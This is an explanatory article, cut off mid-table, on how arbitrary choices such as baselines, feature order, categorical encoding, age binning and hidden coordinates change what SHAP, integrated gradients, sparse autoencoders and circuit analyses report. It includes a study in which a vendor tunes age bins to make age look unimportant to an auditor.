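# How arbitrary representational choices change what interpretability methods report

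## What interpretability methods report and which choices are arbitrary

Interpretability is the study of how a trained machine-learning model turns its inputs into outputs. Most of these models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on data. Someone can read every weight and intermediate result and still not know why the network labelled a photograph "cat". Interpretability methods summarize those numbers in a form people can use. Some score the inputs, some name features inside the network, and some trace the route from input to output.

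Interpretability methods all need settings that the model does not supply, such as what to compare an input with, which axes to write the internal numbers in, and how many features to look for. These choices are arbitrary only in the sense that nothing in the model makes one option right, though the purpose of the study may. If two defensible options lead to different explanations of the same model, it is unclear how much of either explanation is about the model.

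### Attributions

An attribution scores how much each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, contributed to one output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the attribution of a model $f$ at an input $x$ as a vector $\phi(f, x)$ with one number per feature.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) describes, as an example, a network that detects abnormal heartbeats in electrocardiograms. The attribution for a detection is a second curve plotted along the electrocardiogram, high over the part that mattered most and low elsewhere. Researchers call this a saliency map.

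Many attribution methods compare the output $f(x)$ with the output $f(x')$ for a reference input $x'$, called the baseline, which represents the absence of the features. They assign each feature a score, and the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. However the scores are computed, a saliency map shows which parts of the input are important but not how the network processes them.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

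For that, researchers look at the numbers in between. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position, and a neuron is one entry of such a vector. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the positions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from layer $\ell-1$ to layer $\ell$, leaving out a normalisation, as

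$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention block, Attn, moves information between positions, and the multi-layer perceptron, MLP, works on each position separately. Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They therefore trained a second network, with a single hidden layer, to find directions in activation space that they could study instead of neurons. There were many more of these directions than neurons.

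That second network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation vector $a$, rewrites it as a long list $z$ of mostly zero values, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. With the symbols adapted to match the rest of this section, the equations that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give are

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}) \quad \text{(encoder)}, \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} \quad \text{(decoder)}.$$

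The function $\sigma$ keeps the entries of $z$ from going negative and sets most of them to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. A latent is one entry of that dictionary, with its direction and its activation value $z_i$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises $z$ for having too much in it, for instance through the sum of its entries. The researcher sets $\lambda$, the weight on this penalty. Some versions add a term to revive latents that never activate.

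This procedure does not name the latents. To name one, researchers collect the texts on which it is active and identify what those texts have in common, either by reading them or with the help of another language model. For example, one latent that Leask and colleagues study represents "Einstein".

The sparsity term helps determine what the individual entries mean. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that reconstruction alone cannot do this. Applying any invertible transformation to the list and undoing it in the decoder leaves the error unchanged, so a "speech" entry and a "music" entry could each become a blend of the two. Sparsity rules out most of these blends, but several sparse solutions can still score about equally well.

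### Ablation and circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. The usual evidence for a circuit comes from ablation, in which the experimenter replaces a component's activation with another value, such as zero or its activation on a different prompt, and observes how the output changes.

In indirect object identification, a much-studied behaviour, a language model should continue "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to" with "John". Joshi and colleagues work through an experiment on one attention head, a unit inside an attention block. The experimenter runs the model on the prompt, runs it again with the names swapped, and copies the head's activation from the swapped run into the first. If the answer moves from "John" toward "Mary", the head contributes to the behaviour under the tested conditions. This does not show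 that the head is the mechanism, since other paths through the network may carry the same information. A proposed circuit is a list of such heads and the connections between them.

### Invariant, equivariant, identifiable

Swapping latents 3 and 7 of an SAE in both the encoder and the decoder changes only their numbering. The reconstruction $\hat a$ stays the same, and the third and seventh values in the list $z$ trade places.

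The reconstruction is invariant under the swap, meaning the swap leaves it unchanged. The list is equivariant, meaning it changes in a way fully determined by the swap, so anyone who knows about the swap can recover the old list from the new one. The statement "Latent 7 is the Einstein latent" is neither invariant nor equivariant unless its author says which numbering it uses.

Crabbé and van der Schaar define invariance and equivariance for explanations in general. Let $g$ be a transformation of the input that does not change the model's prediction, and let $e(x)$ be the explanation. Invariance requires $e(gx) = e(x)$, and equivariance requires $e(gx) = g\,e(x)$. If the heart trace shifts in time and the prediction stays "abnormal", the saliency map should shift with it (equivariance), while a list of the training examples that most influenced the prediction should stay the same (invariance).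 Existing methods can fail these requirements. In one of their examples, a model gives an image of a T-shirt and a transformed copy exactly the same probability, but the saliency map from Gradient SHAP, a popular method, changes when it should not.

Something is identifiable when the evidence and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. In practice the definition has to allow for harmless differences. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) counts an SAE as nearly identifiable if two independent trainings, on unlimited data, end with approximately the same dictionary and the same lists $z$ up to the order and sign of the latents. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, also allows for differences in scale, because doubling a latent's activation value and halving its direction leaves their product unchanged. Bricken and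 colleagues fixed the scale by giving every direction length one.

Circuits can fail to be identifiable in a far more serious way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two components $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is $A$ OR $B$. A candidate circuit is tested by setting everything outside it to 0 and comparing the output with the full model's. The circuits with only $A$, only $B$, and both all pass perfectly. Preferring smaller circuits still leaves $A$ and $B$ tied, and because swapping them doesn't change the model, no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

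More evidence can distinguish between these circuits. If we set $A$ to 0 in the full network, the output still follows $X$ through $B$, but the circuit with $A$ alone predicts a constant 0. Only the circuit with both components passes this test and the equivalent test for $B$. Ambiguity also arises in a trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) and enumerated its subnetworks. Many of them reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single subnetwork could have several valid interpretations of what its neurons compute.

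### Three kinds of choice

Some choices, mainly the choice of hidden coordinates, don't affect the model's function. Suppose the residual stream at some position holds the vector $(3, 4)$. If we rotate the axes so that the same vector reads $(5, 0)$, and adjust the weights of every layer that writes to the stream or reads from it, every output stays the same even though the second coordinate changes from 4 to 0. A layer that computed $Wa$ now computes $(WR^{-1})(Ra)$, where $R$ is the rotation, and this equals $Wa$. Such a change is called a function-preserving reparameterization. The architecture limits which ones exist. Barez and colleagues explain that inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so those axes are meaningful and an arbitrary rotation would change what the MLP computes.

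If a rewriting leaves the function unchanged but changes the report, the part of the report that changed cannot be a property of the function, and more data will not resolve the difference.

Other choices change what a method measures. The model $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ outputs 10 for the input $(3, 4)$. Against the baseline $(0, 0)$, the two features score 6 and 4. Against the baseline $(3, 1)$, they score 0 and 3. Both pairs are correct, because the first divides up a difference of 10 and the second a difference of 3. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice of baseline as settling the question "Compared to what?", and they argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. The substitute value in an ablation also changes what is measured. If the components outside a circuit in the OR network are set to 1 instead of 0, $A$ alone fails because the output is 1 whatever the input, and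 only the full circuit passes. Setting them to 0 tests whether the circuit still works with the rest of the network switched off, while setting them to 1 tests whether it works with the rest switched on.

A change in the report here is not evidence against the method, because answers to two different questions do not contradict each other. Researchers are at fault only if they report an answer without its question, or pick a question that nobody had a reason to ask. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves researchers free to choose what to explain, what form the explanation may take and how to measure its errors, but treats the best explanation as an objective matter once those choices are made.

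Other choices only add noise, such as the random seed, which fixes the random numbers used in a run. Many attribution methods estimate an average from a sample, and a different seed draws a different sample. Scores from different seeds are therefore separate estimates of the same quantity. A larger sample brings them closer together, and an error bar shows the remaining variation.

A method can give the same results across random seeds and still depend on the choice of coordinates. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) examines a procedure that uses a language model's activations to decide whether a retrieved text contains the evidence for an answer. The procedure shuffles each coordinate separately to produce random data for comparison, so its result depends on the axes. Across five models, rewriting the hidden coordinates changed a median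 of 26% of the decisions, while rerunning the shuffles with a different seed changed none of 1,200.

Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds often learn different dictionaries, and more data does not necessarily make them converge. This is why Nelson and colleagues assume unlimited data in their definition. A difference that remains under that assumption is a failure of identifiability, and averaging over runs would only combine several different answers into one. Changing the seed of the model itself produces a different network, usually with a slightly different function, so a different report may be correct.

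### What a claim is about

How much arbitrary representational choices matter depends on what a claim describes. "Raising the income entry raises the loan score" describes the input-output function, and someone with no access to the weights could check it. If two networks agree on every input, such a claim must be true of both or false of both. For attributions, this requirement is called implementation invariance, and Karasan extends it to statistics computed from hidden activations. A statistic that changes under a function-preserving reparameterization does not describe the function.

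Other claims are about a particular trained network. The OR network computes the same function of $X$ as a simpler one whose output is just $A$, but knocking out $A$ breaks only the simpler network. A method that gave both the same circuit would miss this difference, so for these claims the results should depend to some extent on the weights. It is hard, though, to tell a difference in mechanism from a rewriting of the same mechanism. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) addresses this problem for gradients with respect to the weights. It changes a network's weights in ways that leave its function exactly the same, then checks whether decisions such as which weights to prune also stay the same. The paper also describes an older dispute over attention. Jain and Wallace constructed very different attention patterns that left a model's predictions almost unchanged, and took this as a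 warning against reading attention as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one requires an explanation to do.

Last, a claim may be about the output of one method, for example that an SAE with a particular dictionary size and seed has a latent that is active on text about Einstein. Such a claim is easy to establish and may be enough for practical use, but it leaves open whether the network itself has a unit for Einstein. Bricken and colleagues asked early on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They did not take a side, though they thought the recurrence of similar features across models pointed to something real.

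Papers easily conflate these objects. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They attributed this more to unsettled terminology than to bad experiments. They graded causal strength, so the figure does not measure how often papers conflate these objects, but one of their standard cases is an example, in which an SAE finds a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the activations well and the paper describes those directions as the model's concepts.

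## The order and encoding of input features

The simplest way to compute an attribution is to start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in output at its step. With three features, a baseline $x'$ and the order 1, 2, 3, the credits are

$$f(x_1,x'_2,x'_3)-f(x'),\qquad f(x_1,x_2,x'_3)-f(x_1,x'_2,x'_3),\qquad f(x)-f(x_1,x_2,x'_3).$$

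The credits always sum to $f(x)-f(x')$ because the intermediate terms cancel. Christiansen (2023), in *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions*, calls this a sequential decomposition. Banks use the same procedure and call it walk analysis. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe risk managers who need to know why this year's credit loss forecast differs from last year's. The managers swap in the new loan portfolio, then the new economic scenario, then the new models, and rerun the forecast after each swap.

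### One order at a time

The function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ rises from 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ to 1 at the input $(1,1)$. If we switch on $x_1$ first and credit each feature with the change in output it produces, $x_1$ gets 0, because $f(1,0)=0$, and $x_2$ gets 1. In the other order, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. The feature switched on second gets all the credit, although the function is symmetric in the two features.

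Order matters only where features interact. In an additive function such as $2x_1+x_2$, each feature changes the output by the same amount whatever the value of the other. Christiansen sees no theoretical reason to prefer one order to another. Mei and Lin point out that a bank's walk is exact for every order, but the amounts it assigns can change materially.

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, give an example with "break down" plots, which are bar charts of a sequential attribution. They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex and ticket class. For a two-year-old boy in second class, the model gives a survival probability of 96.4%. Two orders explain that figure as follows, in percentage points:

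| Order in which features are added | Sex | Second class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, class, age | −19 | −6.6 | +81.2 |
| Sex, age, class | −19 | +48 | +26.6 |

In the plot that adds class before age, travelling second class slightly lowers the boy's prediction, because his age is not yet known and most second-class passengers were adults. In the plot that adds age first, second class raises the prediction a lot, because most of the other children were in third class. Both plots are correct for their own order, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell that another order would give a different result. Age and class together contribute 74.6 points in both plots, and the order affects only how that total is split between them.

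How often this happens is less clear. Gosiewska and Biecek produced 5,600 explanations (28 data sets, four models per data set and 50 cases per model) and searched them for pairs of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. They report that about 71% of the explanations contained such an interaction, but the counts they list for the individual data sets come to only about 36%. Even the lower figure makes order dependence common. Their procedure also found interactions in some models that are additive by construction, which they attribute to correlations in the data.

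### Averaging over every order

The usual remedy is to compute the credits for all possible orders and average them. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ features, let $v(S)$ be the model's output with only the features in $S$ switched on, and let $P_i^\pi$ be the set of features that come before feature $i$ in the order $\pi$. Then

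$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\pi)\big]=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The first form averages over all orders, and the second groups the orders in which the same set $S$ precedes $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, so the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ precede $i$.

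For $f=x_1x_2$, the features can be added in two orders. Each feature gets 0 when added first and 1 when added second, so $\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12$. For the boy on the Titanic, the averages are +41 points for age, +24 for second class and −9 for sex. Sex no longer gets −19 because the average includes orders that add it later.

Computing Shapley values exactly for $n$ features requires evaluating $2^n$ sets of features, which is over a million sets for 20 features. For many kinds of model, SHAP, the most widely used software for computing these values, therefore estimates them from a sample of the sets. It also needs background data to supply values for the features that are switched off.

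There is a strong mathematical case that the Shapley value is the right average. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lists four requirements that only the Shapley value satisfies. The credits must add up to the total (efficiency). The credits for a weighted sum of models must equal the same weighted sum of the models' credits (linearity). A feature that never changes the output must get zero credit (nullity), and two features that always make the same difference must get equal credit (symmetry).

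Averaging loses information, however. Each feature also gets ½ under the function $(x_1+x_2)/2$ at the input $(1,1)$. Either feature alone produces half of that function's output there, but none of the output of $x_1x_2$. Gosiewska and Biecek suggest sampling random orders and plotting the spread of each feature's credit next to its average. The spread would be zero for the additive function and would run from 0 to 1 for the product.

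### Choosing an order on purpose

Frye and colleagues think the symmetry requirement is a mistake when we know something about causes. If one feature fully determines another, the two carry the same information and symmetry forces an equal split, even though we might want to give all the credit to the cause. Their asymmetric Shapley values replace the plain average with a weighted one,

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\big[v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\pi)\big],$$

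where the weights $w(\pi)$ are non-negative and sum to one. Efficiency, linearity and nullity still hold. Equal weights give back the ordinary Shapley value, and putting all the weight on one order gives back a sequential attribution.

"Asymmetric Shapley Values" describes two ways to use causal knowledge to restrict the order in which features are switched on. The "distal" version allows only orders in which known causes come before their effects, and the "proximate" version allows only orders in which the effects come first. Both versions fill in the switched-off features with values that are likely given the switched-on ones, so an early feature also gets credit for what it predicts about later features.

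Their main example is a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, and weighted all such orders equally. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which in turn predict income. They attribute roughly 3% of the model's accuracy to sex. This is a substantial part of the model's advantage over always guessing the more common answer, which would be right 76% of the time, compared with 85% for the model.

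Both scores are valid. The asymmetric value measures how well sex predicts the output before any feature downstream of sex is known, which is often what someone investigating discrimination wants to know. The ordinary value averages this with sex's contribution in cases where occupation and marital status are already known.

The order has to come from outside the model, though, and people can get it wrong. It may be fairly secure in medicine. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) recommends asymmetric values as "an honest importance metric" and restricts the order so that genes come before the state of the disease. The order is less certain in social data. In *Paris as a 15-Minute City*, Molnár, Sidló and colleagues (2026) modelled car use on short trips and computed the attributions under two opposite orders, with sociodemographic features either before or after vehicle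 ownership. The score for car ownership changed most, and the score for bicycle ownership hardly changed. They treat this as a test of how sensitive the explanation is to the assumed order, and stress that it does not establish what causes what.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a causes-first order treats indirect connections differently depending on whether the features are causes or effects of the target. Suppose $X$ affects $M$, and $M$ affects the target. The order adds $X$ before $M$, and $X$ keeps its credit. Now suppose the target affects $M$, and $M$ affects $X$, as when a disease causes one symptom that causes another. The order now adds $M$ first, and $X$ gets no credit if it provides no further information about the target once $M$ is known.

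### Deleting features one at a time

Other methods return a set of features instead of scores. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their actual values guarantees the same prediction however the remaining features vary within some allowed range. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features would break the guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard algorithm, which starts with all the features and goes through them in some order. At each feature, a verifier (a program that proves statements about a network's outputs) checks whether the current set would still be sufficient without it. If so, the algorithm permanently drops the feature.

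The order can change which features the result contains and how many. Suppose a model predicts positive when $A$ is on or when $B$ and $C$ are both on, and all three are on in the input. An algorithm that tries to remove $A$ first can drop it, because $B$ and $C$ suffice, but must then keep both. An algorithm that starts with $B$ drops $B$ and $C$ and keeps only $A$. Both $\{B,C\}$ and $\{A\}$ are sufficient and minimal. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), an early paper on the method, warned that a single input can have "myriads" of such explanations.

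Bassan and colleagues compared three orders on a network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. Starting with the pixels to which the output was least sensitive gave sets of 153 pixels on average. Ordering the pixels by Shapley value gave 176, and taking them in sequence gave 231, about 50% more than the first order. Sizes also varied widely within each order, with standard deviations between 136 and 161 pixels.

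Researchers mostly respond by looking for orders that produce small sets. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) lets one feature vary at a time, computes how low the predicted class's score could fall, and starts with the features for which it could fall least. *VeriX* (2022) proposes size as a rough proxy for an explanation's trustworthiness, partly because its sensitivity-based orders gave smaller and more sensible-looking sets than random orders did. Small sets are easier to read, but someone given only the smaller set in the example above would not learn that $B$ and $C$ can produce the prediction without $A$.

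Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, offer a method that discards irrelevant features without going through them in any order. This removes an arbitrary setting from the algorithm, but an input that has several minimal sets still has several. A returned set shows that its features are enough for the prediction. It does not show that the features left out are unimportant. (Searches for circuits that remove a network's components one by one run into the same problem.)

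### Splitting one feature into several columns

Averaging over feature orders removes the dependence on order, but it still uses a fixed list of features, which depends on how someone encoded the data.

Suppose the output is 1 when $A$ and $B$ are both on and 0 otherwise, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Now suppose $A$ is stored as two columns, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and the output requires both of them as well as $B$. The last of the three columns to be added gets all the credit, and each column comes last in a third of the orders. The two $A$ columns together now get ⅔ and $B$ gets ⅓, although nothing about $B$ has changed. If we store $A$ in $k$ columns that the output requires together, $A$'s share becomes $k/(k+1)$, so nine columns would give it 90%.

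Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that Shapley values stay the same if we convert each feature separately by a smooth, reversible rule and rewrite the model to match. Giving age in months instead of years, or income on a logarithmic scale, therefore doesn't change them. Their proof doesn't cover retraining on the converted data, which may produce a different model. Christiansen includes a similar property in his axioms, but requires that the conversion not move the reference point.

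Problems arise when an encoding changes the number of columns, as is routine with categorical features. One-hot encoding turns a category with $K$ possible values into $K$ yes-or-no columns, and dummy encoding turns it into $K-1$. Many analysts then add up the columns' Shapley values to get a score for the category. Amoukou and colleagues show that this sum is generally not the category's own Shapley value. They tested the sum on a simple predictor with one three-valued category and three numerical features. In the case they plot, the sign of the category's score depended on the encoding and was often the opposite of the true sign, and the scores of the numerical features changed too. The errors were large in almost all of 1,000 further cases, and larger with dummy than with one-hot encoding. *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021), which describes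 an earlier version of this experiment, reports that the size of the error was hard to predict from one case to the next.

A good remedy for this problem is to treat the columns of one feature as a single unit that goes on or off together. Amoukou and colleagues prove that this recovers the original Shapley value of the category and of every other feature. If we also want scores for the individual columns, we can use the Owen value, which averages only over orders that keep each group's columns next to one another. In the example with $A_1$, $A_2$ and $B$, there are four such orders. $B$ comes last in two of them and an $A$ column comes last in the other two, so $A$ and $B$ each get ½ again. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) also recommends the Owen value, and calls adding up the encoded columns "a common misconception".

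A more practical approach is to treat the encoding as part of the model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) combines the encoding step and the trained model into one function that takes the original table as input, and runs SHAP on that function. The person's occupation is then one feature, however many columns the model uses for it.

### Binning ages and merging races

The most detailed measurements of encoding effects come from *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025). They used SHAP to explain the predictions of XGBoost, a model that adds up many small decision trees, on two sets of 2018 census survey data from Virginia. ACS Income has 46,144 people and 8 features, and the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. ACS Public Coverage has 25,524 people and 16 features, and the model predicts whether someone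 has public health insurance.

The first group of experiments replaced exact ages with bins of either equal width in years or equal numbers of people. On ACS Income, coarser bins made age look less important on average. For individuals, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking of features. (The data set has 8 features, so a move that large is possible only if the ranking counts one-hot columns separately.) Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped three to five places. The results were far more volatile for one age bracket than for the others.

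They then regrouped the race categories (White, Black, Asian and Other). Setting one group against all the rest lowered the average SHAP value of race in every case. When White was set against the rest, the average fell only a little, but far fewer people had race as their most important feature. Merging White and Black people into one category in the ACS Public Coverage data brought the importance of race close to zero.

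Some of these figures may reflect changes in the model as well as in the explanation. In the first group of experiments, Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for every encoding. A model that cannot distinguish White from Black applicants uses race less, so a lower score for race is correct. Hwang and colleagues also computed the importance of race by adding up the scores of its one-hot columns, a practice that Amoukou and colleagues criticise. Merging categories leaves fewer columns to add up, which may explain part of the fall.

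In the clearest case from Hwang and colleagues, age had a weight of 0.99 and ranked first in the explanation of a model's decision about one person in ACS Income. They then sorted ages into 12 bins of equal width, replaced each age with the median of its bin, and explained the decision again without changing the model. The weight of age fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth. Both explanations agreed with the model's decision to reject the person.

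Binning has this effect because SHAP compares a person with the background population. If a model outputs a person's age and the population's average age is 45, a 22-year-old gets a score of 22 − 45 = −23. If binning replaces 22 with 33 and the average stays the same, the score becomes 33 − 45 = −12, which is closer to zero because 33 is closer to the average.

Hwang and colleagues then showed that a company could exploit this. In their scenario, a vendor wants to use age in its decisions without appearing to. An auditor receives the prepared data and can query the model, but cannot control how the vendor prepared the data. The vendor searches for the bin boundaries that push age furthest down the ranking. It tries 300 sets of boundaries between ages 17 and 94, using Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate. Fidelity must be at least as high as with bins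 of equal width. Fidelity here is the share of people for whom the scores still add up to the originally predicted outcome.

The optimised bins mostly hid age better than equal-width bins, though the advantage shrank as the number of bins grew. Fidelity stayed above 88% for age and was at least 98% for merged race categories. The paper describes the set-up inconsistently. In the description of the experiments, the vendor trains the model on exact ages and changes only what the explainer receives, but in the formal definition, the model is trained on the binned data.

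High fidelity also offers limited reassurance, because the fidelity check cannot detect when credit moves from age to other features. SHAP scores always add up to the model's output for whatever input the explainer receives, minus the average output, so the check passes whenever binning leaves the predicted outcome unchanged.

### Different encodings, different questions

One can argue that this dependence is harmless because changing the encoding, like changing the baseline, changes the question being asked. Amoukou and colleagues note that, in game-theoretic terms, encoding a category as several columns changes the number of players, and that Shapley values divide credit among the players of one particular game. A different encoding defines a different game, so there is no reason to expect the shares to match.

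Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, makes this reply precise for binning, which keeps the number of columns the same. Let $f$ be the trained model, $q$ the step that replaces an age with its bin's representative value, $x$ the person and $B$ the background data. For KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model,

$$\text{SHAP}(f\circ q,\;x,\;B)=\text{SHAP}(f,\;q(x),\;q(B)).$$

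The left side explains the model with binning placed in front of it, while the right side explains the unchanged model for a different person, compared with a different population. The two are exactly equal because KernelSHAP builds its test inputs by combining columns from the person with columns from the background data, and binning a column before or after combining gives the same rows. Binning age in Patel's data into three bins of equal width replaces every age under about 41 with 29.2. The explanation on the right is correct for a 29-year-old with the same job and education.

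To measure the size of the effect on a fixed model, Patel also trained a random forest on an older census data set, froze it, and explained its predictions for 120 people under six ways of binning age. He reran the explainer on unbinned data with different seeds to separate the effect of binning from sampling noise. The change in the SHAP score for age exceeded that noise in all six conditions, with median ratios of change to noise between 2.4 and 59. For LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case, the change exceeded the noise in only two conditions, mainly because LIME is noisier. Between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in their SHAP scores without any change in the predicted class.

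The rankings, however, hardly changed. The median rank correlation before and after binning was above 0.979, and the three most important features stayed the same. Hwang and colleagues' experiments found shifts of 20 places, but those were extreme cases from retrained models with one-hot columns, while Patel reports medians for a fixed model with 12 unsplit features. For a typical person, saying that age is among the top three features seems much safer than giving any particular number for age.

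The reply is mathematically correct, and it also shows which explanation to use. If a lender's system sorts ages into bins to make decisions, the binning is part of the model, and a low score for age describes the system that applicants face. If the lender uses exact ages for decisions and bins them only for the explanation, the explanation describes a system that nobody uses. This is why moving the encoding inside the model, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* does, is a good rule, provided that the encoding steps are the ones used in real decisions. Hwang and colleagues do not propose a technical defence, but they recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model, which would expose the mismatch.

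The reply does not justify a label that hides the difference. Hwang and colleagues label the feature "age" in both plots, so a rejected applicant who reads one of them has no reason to suspect that it concerns an age bracket.

Even after grouping columns, an analyst still has some choice about what counts as a player. The census data that Frye and colleagues used contain both "marital status" and "relationship", which overlap so heavily that knowing one nearly determines the other. An analyst can count them as two features or as one feature about family life. The choice changes the credit assigned to every other feature, and nothing in the model determines which count is right. Mei and Lin advise analysts to settle on such groups before looking at any attributions, and to base them on real relationships among the inputs.

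## The baseline an attribution is measured against

Even with the features fixed, their scores depend on the baseline. In the earlier example of $2x_1+x_2$, changing the baseline changed both the scores and their total. When features interact, a new baseline can change the scores without changing their total.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017, and researchers still use it widely to explain neural networks. It builds on the gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to each feature. The gradient at the input itself can mislead. A network that is already sure of its answer barely reacts to small changes, so its gradient may be close to zero even for features it relies on. Integrated gradients therefore moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

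$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The integral is the average slope for feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is how far the feature travels.

The scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. It holds because the output's rate of change along the line is the sum of the features' contributions, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of points. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses 500 and explains how completeness helps to choose the number. If the scores don't add up to the difference in output, there are too few points. This check can't show whether the baseline is a good choice, because completeness holds for every baseline.

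Integrated gradients also has implementation invariance, because two networks that agree on every input have the same slopes everywhere.

Neither property determines how credit is divided between interacting features. For example, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ outputs 6 at the input $(2,3)$. Its slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and its slope with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$.

- From the baseline $(0,0)$, $x_1$ travels 2 while $x_2$ averages 1.5, and $x_2$ travels 3 while $x_1$ averages 1. Both features score 3.
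- From $(1,0)$, $x_1$ travels only 1 while $x_2$ still averages 1.5, so it scores 1.5. Since $x_1$ now averages 1.5, $x_2$ scores 4.5.
- From $(2,0)$, $x_1$ doesn't move and scores 0, and $x_2$ scores all 6.

The output is 0 at all three baselines, so the total is 6 each time. Someone who saw only the total would not notice that the baseline had changed.

### What counts as absent

Because of the factor $x_i-x'_i$, the method gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel scores zero, however much the network relies on it. In one example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a network correctly recognises a killer whale, but the map does not highlight the black parts of the whale. With a baseline of another colour, pixels of that colour score zero instead.

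The same article gives a medical version. A model predicts a patient's risk from measurements that include blood sugar, and the baseline sets every measurement to zero. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, but a patient with that reading would get a score of zero for it. That score would be correct for a missing measurement, because a method should not credit an absent feature, but here 0 represents both a missing measurement and a very alarming one.

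Researchers have proposed many alternatives, each with its own meaning of "absent". For images, the main ones are:

| Baseline | What "absent" means | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | The pixel has the lowest possible value | Dark objects get no credit |
| Mean of the data | The pixel has its average value | The mean may be an input that never occurs |
| Farthest possible image | The pixel has the extreme value farthest from its own | The baseline still carries a lot of information about the original |
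| Blurred copy | Fine detail is missing | Smooth areas get little credit |
| Random noise | The pixel could have any value | Pixels that happen to match the noise get no credit |
| Other images from the data | The pixel has the value it has in some other image | The estimate needs more samples |
| Maximum-entropy prediction | The model favours no class | Finding such an input requires further settings |

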